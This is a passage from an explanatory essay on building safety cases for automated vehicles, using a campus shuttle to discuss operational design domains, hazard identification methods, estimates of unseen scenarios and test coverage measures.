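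The evidence for G1 comes from conditions in the ODD. To conclude that the shuttle is safe on the new campus, the developers must also assume that the campus has no conditions outside the ODD, or that the shuttle can safely handle any that exist there. That assumption is false on the hill, so the conclusion no longer follows. ISO expects the target domain to extend beyond the ODD in many deployments and calls for risk mitigation when it does.

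The ODD can also differ from the campus where the two seem to match. A group representing vulnerable road users told HORIBA MIRA that cyclists typically ride at 10 or 15 mph, but that some reach 30 mph. The shuttle takes about 4 seconds to stop on a wet road. In that time a cyclist covers about 27 metres at 15 mph and about 53 metres at 30 mph. If the developers considered only the slower riders, an ODD that just says "cyclists" would not show that the faster ones had been left out. The campus can change after launch too, for instance if a company starts renting out electric scooters.

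### Arguing that the context is right

The first stage of SACE provides a pattern for the confidence argument for G1's operating context. The top claim, G1.1, is that the context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. Two claims support G1.1, one about the ODD (G1.2) and one about the scenarios (G1.4).

G1.2 is the claim that the ODD correctly defines where the shuttle can safely do its job. To support it, the developers first claim that the ODD covers every element that could affect safety (G1.5). Hawkins and colleagues ask them to include encounters unrelated to the system's task, such as a football rolling across the shuttle's path. The developers then claim that the ODD describes each element in enough detail (G1.3). G1.5 fails on the second campus because the ODD leaves out the slope, and G1.3 fails because the ODD doesn't describe cyclists in enough detail to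 account for the fast ones.

An ODD with too little detail can leave out properties that affect safety. If the office robot's ODD lists only "walls" and "doors", it omits their material, the property that matters most because lidar can miss translucent walls. Likewise, a single entry for "people" in the shuttle's ODD would not distinguish children from adults, although a parked van hides a child more easily.

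However, each extra distinction multiplies the work. If the shuttle's engineers consider five levels of rain, four of light and three kinds of surface, with "people" as a single category, they have 60 combinations to examine. Dividing people into adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists raises the total to 240, and distinguishing three speeds for each raises it to 720. The engineers cannot divide every attribute this finely.

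A distinction is reasonable to include if it changes what the shuttle can sense, how the shuttle should behave or how badly someone could be hurt. The difference between children and adults affects all three, while the name of the company that owns a delivery van affects none. The level of detail needed also depends on the design. A wall's material matters a great deal for a robot that relies on lidar, but may matter less for one that also uses ultrasound. Developers who change the sensors therefore have to check the level of detail again.

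The evidence for G1.5 is a validation report on the ODD, but a complete description of the operating conditions does not show that the shuttle can handle all of them. Only design work and testing can show whether its sensors detect a child in rain of 5 millimetres an hour. G1.2 therefore remains provisional for much of the project, and Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to widen or narrow the ODD as they learn more.

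G1.4 is the claim that the developers have completely and correctly identified the relevant scenarios. On an open street, the practical aim is to miss as few as possible. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experienced people from a range of backgrounds review the scenarios, with simulations to help them picture each one. For the shuttle, a groundskeeper who has spent ten years watching students cross the path might contribute more than another software engineer. Developers can also compare their list of scenarios with data from systems already in operation.

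### Four roles for one limit

A limit can appear in several places in a safety case, and its role depends on where it appears. The table below shows the shuttle's rain limit as context, an assumption, a claim and a requirement.

| Role | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Context | G1 applies "in rain of up to 5 mm/h". | A confidence argument that the limit is right |
| Assumption | Rain on the route never exceeds 5 mm/h while the shuttle is running. | None within the argument |
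| Claim | The shuttle detects rain heavier than 5 mm/h within 30 seconds. | Tests against a calibrated rain gauge |
| Requirement | When rain exceeds 5 mm/h, the shuttle shall stop at the next safe place. | Evidence that the shuttle does so |

Writing the limit as context narrows the claim, so a cloudburst does not make G1 false, because G1 does not cover cloudbursts. If the limit is written as an assumption, it is a statement about the weather. The first cloudburst makes that statement false and undermines any conclusion that relies on it. Few reviewers should accept such an assumption for a vehicle that runs outdoors.

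Writing the limit as a claim about detection gives engineers something they can test before launch. It also reveals a weakness in the wording, since the shuttle could travel about 200 metres at full speed in those 30 seconds. The engineers might therefore set the alarm at 4 mm/h. The requirement then specifies what the shuttle must do with the information. A requirement could also apply to people: "The operator shall not send out a shuttle when the forecast exceeds 5 mm/h."

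Loba and colleagues give a similar example of driverless lorries that travel between logistics centres. A context element excludes heavy snowfall from the ODD. One claim is that the vehicle determines the snowfall correctly, and another is that leaving the ODD triggers a manoeuvre to bring the lorry to a stable state, such as a stop. Their starting template had no claim about the manoeuvre, so they added one, and they say that such an omission would require correcting the template itself. A developer can easily write an exclusion and build a detector for it but forget to argue that the vehicle acts on the result.

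Splitting responsibility for a limit between organisations creates another risk. The shuttle's manufacturer may assume that the university will suspend the service in heavy rain, while the university assumes that the shuttle will stop itself. Each safety case then looks sound on its own, but the shuttle keeps running in the rain. MISRA warns that invalid assumptions about another party's work can undermine the top claim even when every supporting claim is true. Because no single organisation is responsible for all road transport, MISRA recommends that each one document its significant assumptions about the others. For the shuttle, the manufacturer's assumption should appear as a requirement in the university's safety case, with a named person responsible for it.

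### Can developers define a hazard away?

Suppose tests show that the shuttle's sensors miss small children in rain heavier than 3 millimetres an hour. The developers could fit better sensors, or they could lower the ODD's rain limit from 5 millimetres an hour to 3, which would make G1 easier to support without changing the shuttle. Critics can fairly object that the shuttle could still encounter children in heavier rain.

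The objection succeeds against any safety case whose top claim covers only the ODD, because such a case does not address a shuttle caught in rain of 4 millimetres an hour. It is weaker against a case that includes SACE's G7, the claim about safety outside the operating context. Each exclusion then requires the developers either to prevent the shuttle from meeting the excluded condition or to detect the condition and respond safely. Narrowing the limit also adds to this work. If rain passes 5 millimetres an hour on 20 occasions a year during the shuttle's working hours, and 3 millimetres an hour on 60, lowering the limit from 5 to 3 triples the number of times the shuttle must cope with leaving its ODD.

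Some exclusions are fairly easy to enforce. HORIBA MIRA quotes Waymo's explanation that passengers cannot choose a destination outside the approved area and that the software will not plan a route beyond it. A clock can keep the shuttle in its depot after sunset. Narrowing the ODD reduces the risk in these cases because the vehicle actually avoids the excluded condition.

Weather is harder to exclude because it can change during a trip, and a sensor that works poorly in rain may also be poor at measuring it. Conditions that the system cannot reliably detect are even harder to exclude. If the shuttle often misses pedestrians in dark clothing, excluding them from the ODD achieves nothing, because the shuttle would have to detect them to determine that it had left its ODD. Similarly, a robot that cannot detect glass doors cannot determine that it has reached one. The building's managers could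 prevent this by putting opaque film on every door, but the university cannot control what its students wear.

The standards for writing operational design domains (ODDs) leave it largely to the safety case to show that a vehicle can detect when it has left its ODD. ISO requires developers to define each attribute so that the vehicle can determine whether it is still inside the ODD, but neither ISO 34503 nor BSI's guide covers the requirements for monitoring those attributes. A developer could follow both documents, exclude heavy rain and still have no evidence that the vehicle would detect it.

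## How can anyone show that the dangerous situations have been found?

A well-written ODD describes the conditions in which the shuttle will operate, but not what can go wrong in them. G3, the claim that the developers have mitigated every hazardous scenario, also depends on a list of those scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues explain how to produce the list in the second stage of SACE.

The developers first break each operating scenario into steps. Some steps are understanding points, written as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a person in the shuttle's path?" Others are decision points, where the shuttle chooses between options such as keeping its speed and slowing down. The developers then search the ODD for anything that could affect each step. For each decision point, they write down the outcome of each combination of the real state of the surroundings, the shuttle's belief about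 that state, and the option it chooses.

Suppose the shuttle is approaching a parked delivery van at 25 km/h on a wet road, and a child may step out from behind the van when the shuttle is 10 metres away. Part of the table might look like this.

| Child behind the van? | Shuttle's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Child | Keep speed | Hits the child |
| Yes | No child | Keep speed | Hits the child |
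| Yes | No child | Slow to 15 km/h | Stops in time |
| No | Child | Brake hard | Standing passengers may fall |
| No | No child | Keep speed | Safe |

Even if the shuttle brakes as soon as the child appears, it is still moving at about 17 km/h when it reaches them. If it had already slowed to 15 km/h, it would have stopped after 6.4 metres. The dangerous decision is therefore to approach the van at full speed, and the shuttle makes that decision before the child appears.

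The resulting entry on the list is "The shuttle is approaching a parked van, a child is behind the van, and the shuttle keeps its speed." Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of the entry because a wrong belief is only a possible cause of the decision. Engineers who wrote "the camera misses the child" might buy a better camera, but no camera can see through a van. Describing the decision instead directs them toward requiring the shuttle to slow down near parked vans.

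The top claim in the argument pattern for this stage is that the developers have identified all the hazardous scenarios (G2.1). They support it with claims about how they made the list (G2.2) and how they validated it (G2.3). G2.2 depends on whether they analysed the right decisions (G2.4) and considered the shuttle's interactions with its surroundings (G2.5). The evidence for G2.4 and G2.5 is the developers' own analysis report, so any independent check has to come from G2.3.

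### HAZOP and STPA

Two established methods help teams fill in such tables. The first, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), comes from the chemical industry and is good at exposing how a planned action can go wrong. A team applies guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "other than" to each intended step. For the step "the shuttle slows down before the van", "late" leads the team to consider a shuttle that starts to slow only when it is alongside the van, and "other than" leads them to consider one that swerves.

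Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, and her colleagues developed STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which can include people and organisations, that give commands and receive feedback. They then ask whether each command would be unsafe if it were missing, if it were given at all, if it came too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long. On the campus, a remote dispatcher might tell the shuttle to set off while someone is still boarding. Every component would work as designed, and a HAZOP of the shuttle's driving could easily miss the problem.

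ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) has an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles. STPA is thorough, but Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, point out that it can produce a very large number of scenarios, few of which are rare, extreme cases. Both methods also rely on participants to think of specific situations, such as one involving a child, because a word like "late" only prompts a question about timing.

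### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO (2022) published the final version of that standard, ISO 21448, the following year. The standard covers harm caused by functional insufficiencies when no part has broken, and it sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and the shuttle waits. | Area 4: a student carries a mattress along the path and the shuttle stops, although nobody planned for mattresses. |
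| Hazardous | Area 2: a child steps out from behind a van on a wet road. | Area 3: someone in a parade costume crosses and the camera takes them for a banner. |

Writing down the Area 3 example moves it to Area 2, because the scenario is then known. If the engineers then change the shuttle so that it stops for people in costume, the scenario moves to Area 1. Developers can test Area 2 scenarios directly. For Area 3, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests among the standard's recommended methods.

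Engineers can also look for Area 3 scenarios in data they already have. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes a statistical test for scenes in which a vehicle's sensing performs poorly. If poor results occur more often than known causes and chance would explain, engineers infer that their list is missing a cause. The test needs a record of what was actually in each scene, so it cannot find a costumed pedestrian whom nobody labelled.

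No developer can show that Area 3 is empty. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard's test is instead whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The test depends on how often the shuttle would meet such scenarios, not how many exist, so a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in a million years matter less than one that occurs every week.

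According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, even if the average risk is low. If the developers learn that the shuttle often fails to detect wheelchair users, they cannot excuse this on the grounds that few people on campus use wheelchairs.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of road testing needed to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. All the methods had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving in the real environment. Developers therefore need a way to judge from their road data how much they have yet to see.

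### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers who keep driving until new types of encounter become rare may still not have seen them all. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows this with a simple model of K equally likely types, in which the expected number still unseen after n encounters is K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 1,000 types and 3,000 encounters, about 50 types remain unseen, even though only one encounter in 20 now reveals a new type.

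Real types are not equally likely, and nobody knows how many there are. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of Alan Turing's work, requires neither assumption:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If the shuttle's developers record 10,000 encounters and 20 types appear only once, the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent.

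This works because an encounter whose type appears only once in the records would have been new if it had come last. That is true of 20 of the 10,000 encounters. If each of the 10,000 was equally likely to have come last, the chance that the last one was of a new type is about 20 in 10,000.

The estimate gets more accurate with more data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.6/n, where n is the number of encounters. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error could be up to 0.8 percentage points, four times the estimate. But this worst case arises when around two in five encounters are one-offs. With only 20 one-offs, the typical error is roughly a tenth as large.

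At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a shuttle with 500 encounters a day would meet something new about once a day. Most of these new encounters might be harmless, because the estimate covers every unseen type, both hazardous (Area 3) and harmless (Area 4).

### When can data collection stop?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a stopping rule based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. Developers sort their recorded scenarios into types and work out how common each type is. They then add a hypothetical unseen type, with a probability they choose, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. Repeating the simulation many times shows how much data they need for a given level of confidence.

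In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recorded scenarios of 45 types. They calculate that they need 46,561 to be 99 per cent confident of seeing every type, including a hypothetical one that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios. They have enough data, so they can stop collecting. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, they would need 512,982.

The number of draws needed to find every type of dangerous situation depends almost entirely on the rarest type. The chance of missing a type with probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this falls to 1 per cent after about 46,050 draws.

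Hauer and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that, with 99 per cent probability, no unseen type that common exists. Their calculation considers a single hypothetical type, so it shows only that any one such type would probably have appeared. If there were 500 of them, together making up 5 per cent of traffic, about three would probably still be missing after 50,000 scenarios. The study also illustrates how the rule works but does not show that any real road meets it, because three of its four data sets are fictional and the other has only six types.

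Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to real traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They took about 14,000 three-second scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways and trained a neural network to group them by the movements of up to nine vehicles. They then calculated how many scenarios would give them 95 per cent confidence of seeing every category, including a hypothetical one that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios.

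| Categories | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The same recordings therefore pass with 64 categories and fail with 128. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number. They describe their figures as approximate because they ran fewer simulations than the method requires. They also balanced the data so that lane changes were far more common than on a real motorway, so the category frequencies do not reflect actual traffic.

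### Where the estimates fail

The motorway result shows a weakness that the Good-Turing estimate shares, because both depend on how people define the types. If the shuttle's developers sorted every encounter into "person" or "object", they would soon have no types seen only once, and the estimated chance of meeting a new type would be zero. But if they recorded the colour of every coat, almost every encounter would count as new.

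In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 78 states. The finer division raised the share of the data in states with too few examples, although the data had not changed. With a still finer division of another data set, about 95 per cent of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples.

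Developers can reduce this problem by fixing the types before they collect the data and by splitting a type only where they would make the same distinction in the ODD. They should also report the estimate for coarser and finer divisions, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a safety case that gives only one estimate.

The calculations also assume that encounters are independent and that the environment stays the same. A hundred encounters with one crowd on one afternoon are not independent. Data from the summer holidays reveal little about the first week of term, and Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore asks separately whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the ODD and whether the scenarios describe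 all the relevant details in the data. If all the recordings were made in summer, the scenarios could describe them fully while the data still lacked relevant details from other seasons.

Finally, the estimates measure frequency, not harm. The 0.2 per cent could consist of harmless situations, such as unusual hats, or dangerous ones, such as toddlers on tricycles. To account for harm, Pal and colleagues multiply the probability of each poorly represented state by a weight for its consequences. In their illustration, climbing stairs is slightly more common than falling forwards, but the fall contributes more to the total because it has a higher weight. This works for states with a few examples, but nobody can choose the weight for a type that nobody has seen. If the developers assumed that every unseen type could be fatal, 0.2 per cent would be far too high.

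### The long tail

Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that developers will never collect all the rare events that matter. Each is so unlikely that it will probably be missing from the data, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Many of these events involve only familiar things. For example, if someone is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then continue when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round.

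The shuttle's 20 one-offs might come from 2,000 different types, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any encounter. If the developers dealt with all 20, they would reduce the chance of meeting something new only from 0.2 per cent to 0.198 per cent. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that, with a heavy tail, a developer using ISO 21448 may not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the vehicle is safe.

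Koopman also doubts that developers can always fix the cases they do find. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

A vehicle does not need to recognise an event to handle it safely. A shuttle that brakes for any solid object in its path will stop for a kangaroo, a mattress or a runaway shopping trolley. This one general response can move thousands of unlisted scenarios from Area 3 to Area 4. The developers then have a more manageable claim to support, namely that the shuttle detects anything large enough to matter and that stopping for it is safe.

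This reply works well for physical obstacles but less well for misunderstandings. A shuttle that mistakes the worker's sign for a fixed one still detects every object correctly, so nothing triggers more cautious driving. Koopman accepts that developers need to catch only enough rare events to make the remaining risk tolerable, and sees remote human assistants as the practical way to handle the rest. But the vehicle has to detect when it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene, which can be tens of seconds. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 70 metres in ten seconds, so it would usually have to stop before the assistant could help.

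Koopman thinks that catching enough of the tail without such help is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. He bases this judgement on incidents and experience, since nobody has measured the tail. Still, it shows why a long list of scenarios cannot support G2.1 on its own. The developers also need evidence that the shuttle behaves sensibly when it meets something not on the list.

### Scenarios written by language models

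Developers have begun to use language models to search for rare cases. Hodge and colleagues describe several earlier systems. One builds scenarios from crash reports and road diagrams. Another, SERA, analyzes a vehicle's failures and retrieves similar scenarios from a database. These systems need a record of past failures or crashes, and Hodge and colleagues wanted a system that could find weaknesses without such a record.

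The system runs on a laptop. One language model receives a description of the robot, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and writes scenarios in batches of four. A different model criticises them and the first revises them. Software checks the format, then runs each scenario in a simulator. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios. If the robot copes, the first model receives a list of recent scenarios and must write something different from them.

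The robot's task was to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding stationary obstacles. Hodge and colleagues compared the scenario-generating system with two ways of placing obstacles and tiles at random. Each method produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of the random runs, but succeeded less often and collided more often in the generated scenarios. One of the worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point and led to 89 collisions in 50 attempts. Another caused no collisions even though obstacles blocked the most direct routes, so a scenario that sounds difficult may not be.

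The comparison does not show whether the models found cleverer layouts or just more crowded ones, because they usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods used fewer on average. A random method that always used the maximum would have been a fairer test. The models also repeated the same patterns and covered the room less evenly than random placement did, and some scenarios exceeded the ten-obstacle limit. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches together.

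Making scenarios realistic is another problem for systems on public roads. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, quotes a practitioner who was concerned that AI-generated critical scenarios can stop representing actual driving. No interviewee reported an established way to tell when a collection of scenarios is complete or realistic enough.

Each credible failure that a model finds moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, which is useful whatever method produced the scenario. But developers cannot put generated scenarios into the Good-Turing formula, because the model does not generate them in proportion to how often they occur on the road. A thousand generated scenarios without a new failure might mean that the shuttle is robust or that the model has stopped producing new kinds of scenarios.

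Language models can contribute more to G2.3, the claim about validating the list. The shuttle's developers could ask a model for hazardous scenarios on the campus without showing it their list. If it produced 50 credible ones and 45 were already on the list, the other five would immediately reveal gaps. The 45 matches would be weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the model probably learned from many of the same accident reports and textbooks as the engineers.

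## How much of the environment must tests cover?

Each hazardous scenario has endless variants. A child can step out from behind a van in any light, in any rain that the ODD permits, and at any distance from the shuttle. The developers can test only some of these variants, so they need reason to believe that the rest would turn out the same way.

SACE covers those grounds in Stage 8, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026. The stage supports G8, the claim that evidence shows the shuttle meets a particular safety requirement. If the evidence comes from tests, the developers must argue that the shuttle passed them (G8.3), that the tests were sufficient for the whole operating context (G8.4) and that the results are trustworthy (G8.5).

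G8.4 is usually the hardest of these to support. The developers justify it in a verification plan, which covers four questions:

- Is there a test for every safety requirement?
- Do the tests include enough values of each ODD feature, and enough combinations of features?
- Do they cover the operating scenarios?
- Do they include enough edge cases, meaning rare and hard-to-predict events that could do serious harm?

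Hawkins and colleagues give no numerical threshold for sufficient coverage, and they call justifying any particular level a major challenge. The first question only requires record-keeping, but the answers to the others depend on what the developers decide to count.

### Single values, pairs and triples

The shuttle must stop for a person in its path. Suppose the developers pick five conditions that might affect whether it stops and divide each into four values.

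| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, up to 1 mm/h, 1 to 2.5 mm/h, 2.5 to 5 mm/h |
| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun ahead, low sun behind |
| Person | Adult, child, wheelchair user, cyclist |
| Hidden by | Nothing, parked van, hedge, other pedestrians |
| Shuttle speed | 10, 15, 20 or 25 km/h |

The number of tests they need depends on how many conditions they want to combine.

| The tests include every... | Number to cover | Fewest tests |
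|---|---|---|
| Single value | 20 | 4 |
| Pair of values | 160 | 16 |
| Triple of values | 640 | 64 |
| Full combination | 1,024 | 1,024 |

There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs. Each test sets all five conditions, so it covers ten pairs. Sixteen tests are therefore enough if no pair repeats, and mathematicians know how to construct such a set. The same reasoning gives 64 tests for the triples.

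Covering every pair of values is a popular compromise. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a coverage measure for simulated driving, counts pairs as well as single values because failures often arise when the surroundings and the vehicle's behaviour interact. But some failures depend on three conditions at once. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect a child beside a hedge only when low sun shines into the camera. The 16 tests contain 160 of the 640 possible triples, so the chance that they include this one is one in four.

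How testers divide each condition into values also matters. A single test at 3 mm/h would cover the shuttle's top band of rain, even though the sensors perform worse at 5 mm/h. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides rain into three classes for a self-parking car, and its "heavy" class starts at 7.7 mm/h and has no upper limit. If testers counted coverage by those classes, a test at 8 mm/h would count as covering even the heaviest rain. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) partly addresses this problem by requiring the minimum test set to include both ends of each range where feasible, as well as every combination of two or three influential factors.

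### What one pass is worth

Even testing all 1,024 combinations once would give little evidence of how often the shuttle fails in any one of them. A shuttle that fails half the time in a given combination still has an even chance of passing a single test there. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in a combination is below 10 per cent, the developers need 29 passes in a row, and to get below 1 per cent they need 299. Doing that for every combination would take 306,176 tests.

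The repetitions also have to differ from each other. If a simulator gives the same result every time, passing the same test 299 times provides no more evidence than passing it once. The developers have to vary whatever the five conditions leave open, such as the child's height, clothing and direction of movement.

A test can also pass despite a fault. If the camera misses the child but the lidar detects them, the shuttle stops and the test passes. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this point using an older model of software testing. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it exercises the faulty part, the fault disturbs the system's internal state and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a combination guarantees only the first condition, so they treat coverage as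 necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Projection coverage for learned components

The software that finds pedestrians in camera images learns from examples, so its developers also need to know which conditions their images include. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) adapts combination counting to this problem. Its measure checks, for each set of k conditions, whether the images include every possible combination of their values. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of all 20 but only 1,710 combinations of two.

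Experts can also weight each value to set how many images it needs. If "child" and "low sun ahead" each have a weight of 3, the developers need nine images of a child in low sun, while a pair of ordinary values might need only one.

Cheng and colleagues built a prototype for software that detects the car in front. They described the road by six conditions, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether there was oncoming traffic. Starting from five images, their program repeatedly searched for the combination of conditions that would cover the most missing pairs of values, and a driving simulator produced a matching image. After six new images, the set covered all 69 possible pairs. They excluded one other pair because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road.

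The result shows that the method can fill gaps efficiently. It also shows that full coverage can be weak evidence of safety, because 11 images are too few to justify trusting a detector. Cheng and colleagues report how coverage grew, but not whether the new images exposed any detector errors.

Stefani and colleagues point out that counting conditions has a further limit, because a neural network may treat two very different scenes as nearly the same, or two similar scenes as very different. Tests that cover every weather and lighting condition may therefore miss some of the distinctions that the network has learned.

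### How the denominator changes the result

Stefani and colleagues' study of VerticalCAS illustrates how much a coverage figure depends on what developers divide by. VerticalCAS is an aircraft system that uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is close. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for test data that cover the whole ODD, and Stefani and colleagues interpret completeness strictly, requiring at least one data point for every relevant combination.

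The first count used five variables, including the height difference and the time until the aircraft are closest, and gave 55,296,000 combinations. Removing the second aircraft's rate of climb, which the simulations had held fixed, and the system's previous advice left 192,000 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data filled 6,455 of these, or 3.36 per cent.

Next, they excluded combinations that they thought could not lead to a near miss. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, so it can close a gap of at most 320 feet in six seconds. They added the 100 feet that count as a near miss and excluded height differences of more than 420 feet with six seconds to go. They also excluded aircraft that were already moving apart vertically. The data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The percentage fell because the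 exclusions removed most of the combinations that the flights had covered.

The same flights would cover at most about 0.1 per cent of the original 55 million combinations. There are reasons for using either total, so a reader needs to see the exclusions as well as the percentage. The exclusion based on climb rate follows from physics, provided the other aircraft flies level. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to justify, because bad advice could turn one back towards the other. A safety case that relied on this exclusion would need separate evidence that the system does not give such advice.

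Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD, so the low figures are not evidence against VerticalCAS itself. The method's most useful output is its list of empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

### Coverage of a scenario database

Developers often derive tests from recordings of real traffic, which they sort into scenarios and store in a database. They then have to check how well the database covers both the ODD and the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four measures of this coverage.

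| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tags | Whether each type of scenario occurs often enough with each relevant feature of the ODD |
| Time | The share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario |
| Road users | The share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario |
| Road users over time | The share of the time for which each relevant road user is part of a scenario |

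They tried the measures on drone recordings of German motorways, treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. They used ten types of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags for the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles. Every tag appeared at least ten times with every type of scenario, which gave full tag coverage at that threshold. None of the tags described the weather, so this result doesn't show whether the recordings covered driving in rain.

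Only about 75 per cent of recorded moments belonged to a scenario. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100 per cent. That may be sensible, but a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect and describe almost nothing about the driving. The figure can also rise if software detects scenarios that never happened.

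Coverage of road users was complete for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. It fell substantially when the analysis included other lanes or vehicles behind, because few of the ten scenario types involve those vehicles. This result is more useful than the 75 per cent figure because it shows developers where to look for missing scenario types. For the shuttle, a similar check might show that the database includes all the road users in front of the vehicle but hardly any cyclists overtaking it.

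### ODD-driven coverage, step by step

A simple count gives a rare combination as much weight as an everyday one. Weissensteiner and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Operational design domain driven coverage* (2023), which weights each test by exposure. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, describe the process, which has six steps:

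1. Describe the ODD using a standard taxonomy.
2. Identify what could disturb the vehicle's driving, and turn this into scenarios with ranges instead of fixed values, such as "a cyclist crosses at 5 to 30 mph".
3. Use traffic data to estimate how likely each value in a range is.
4. Divide each range into sections and choose one value to represent each section.
5. Run the resulting tests and assess them with safety measures.
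6. Add up the coverage, then decide whether to deploy the vehicle, change the ODD or do more testing.

The contribution of a section running from a to b is the probability that a real value falls inside it:

contribution = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Here f(x) describes how likely each value x is. Suppose 60 per cent of cyclists on the campus ride at up to 12 mph, 39 per cent at 12 to 20 mph and 1 per cent at over 20 mph. Tests at 10 and 15 mph would then cover the speed ranges of 99 per cent of cyclists, but the remaining 1 per cent would include the 30 mph riders, who leave the shuttle the least time to react.

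A third test at 22 mph would raise coverage to 100 per cent, even though no test had been run at 30 mph. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore add a second criterion, which limits how far the values in a section may vary from the one that represents them. They use a clustering method to choose sections whose values lie close together. A developer who claims full coverage from a few broad sections scores worse on this criterion than one who tests more, narrower sections.

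They tried the approach on two scenarios at a single road junction. Using the traffic data instead of treating every value as equally likely cut the number of tests needed for the same variation by 83 per cent in one scenario and 76 per cent in the other. These reductions are based on how closely the tests represent ordinary traffic, so the smaller set might not find as many failures.

Stefani and colleagues object that the method does not account for interactions between parameters. The junction example modelled a vehicle's heading and its position in the lane together in one scenario, but otherwise treated the parameters as independent. If fast cyclists on the campus mostly appear at dusk, separate estimates for speed and light would understate how often high speed and poor light coincide.

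The threshold for acceptable coverage is also debatable. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73 per cent, the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of the mean. If the remaining 0.27 per cent of the shuttle's 500 daily encounters fell outside the tested range, that would be more than one a day. The threshold comes from a statistical convention, so justifying it requires a separate argument about what could happen in those encounters.

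### Why tests should not simply mirror normal service

Most traffic is uneventful, so a set of tests that copies it will be mostly uneventful too. In the motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues used, following a steadily moving vehicle was 125 times as common as merging into an occupied lane.

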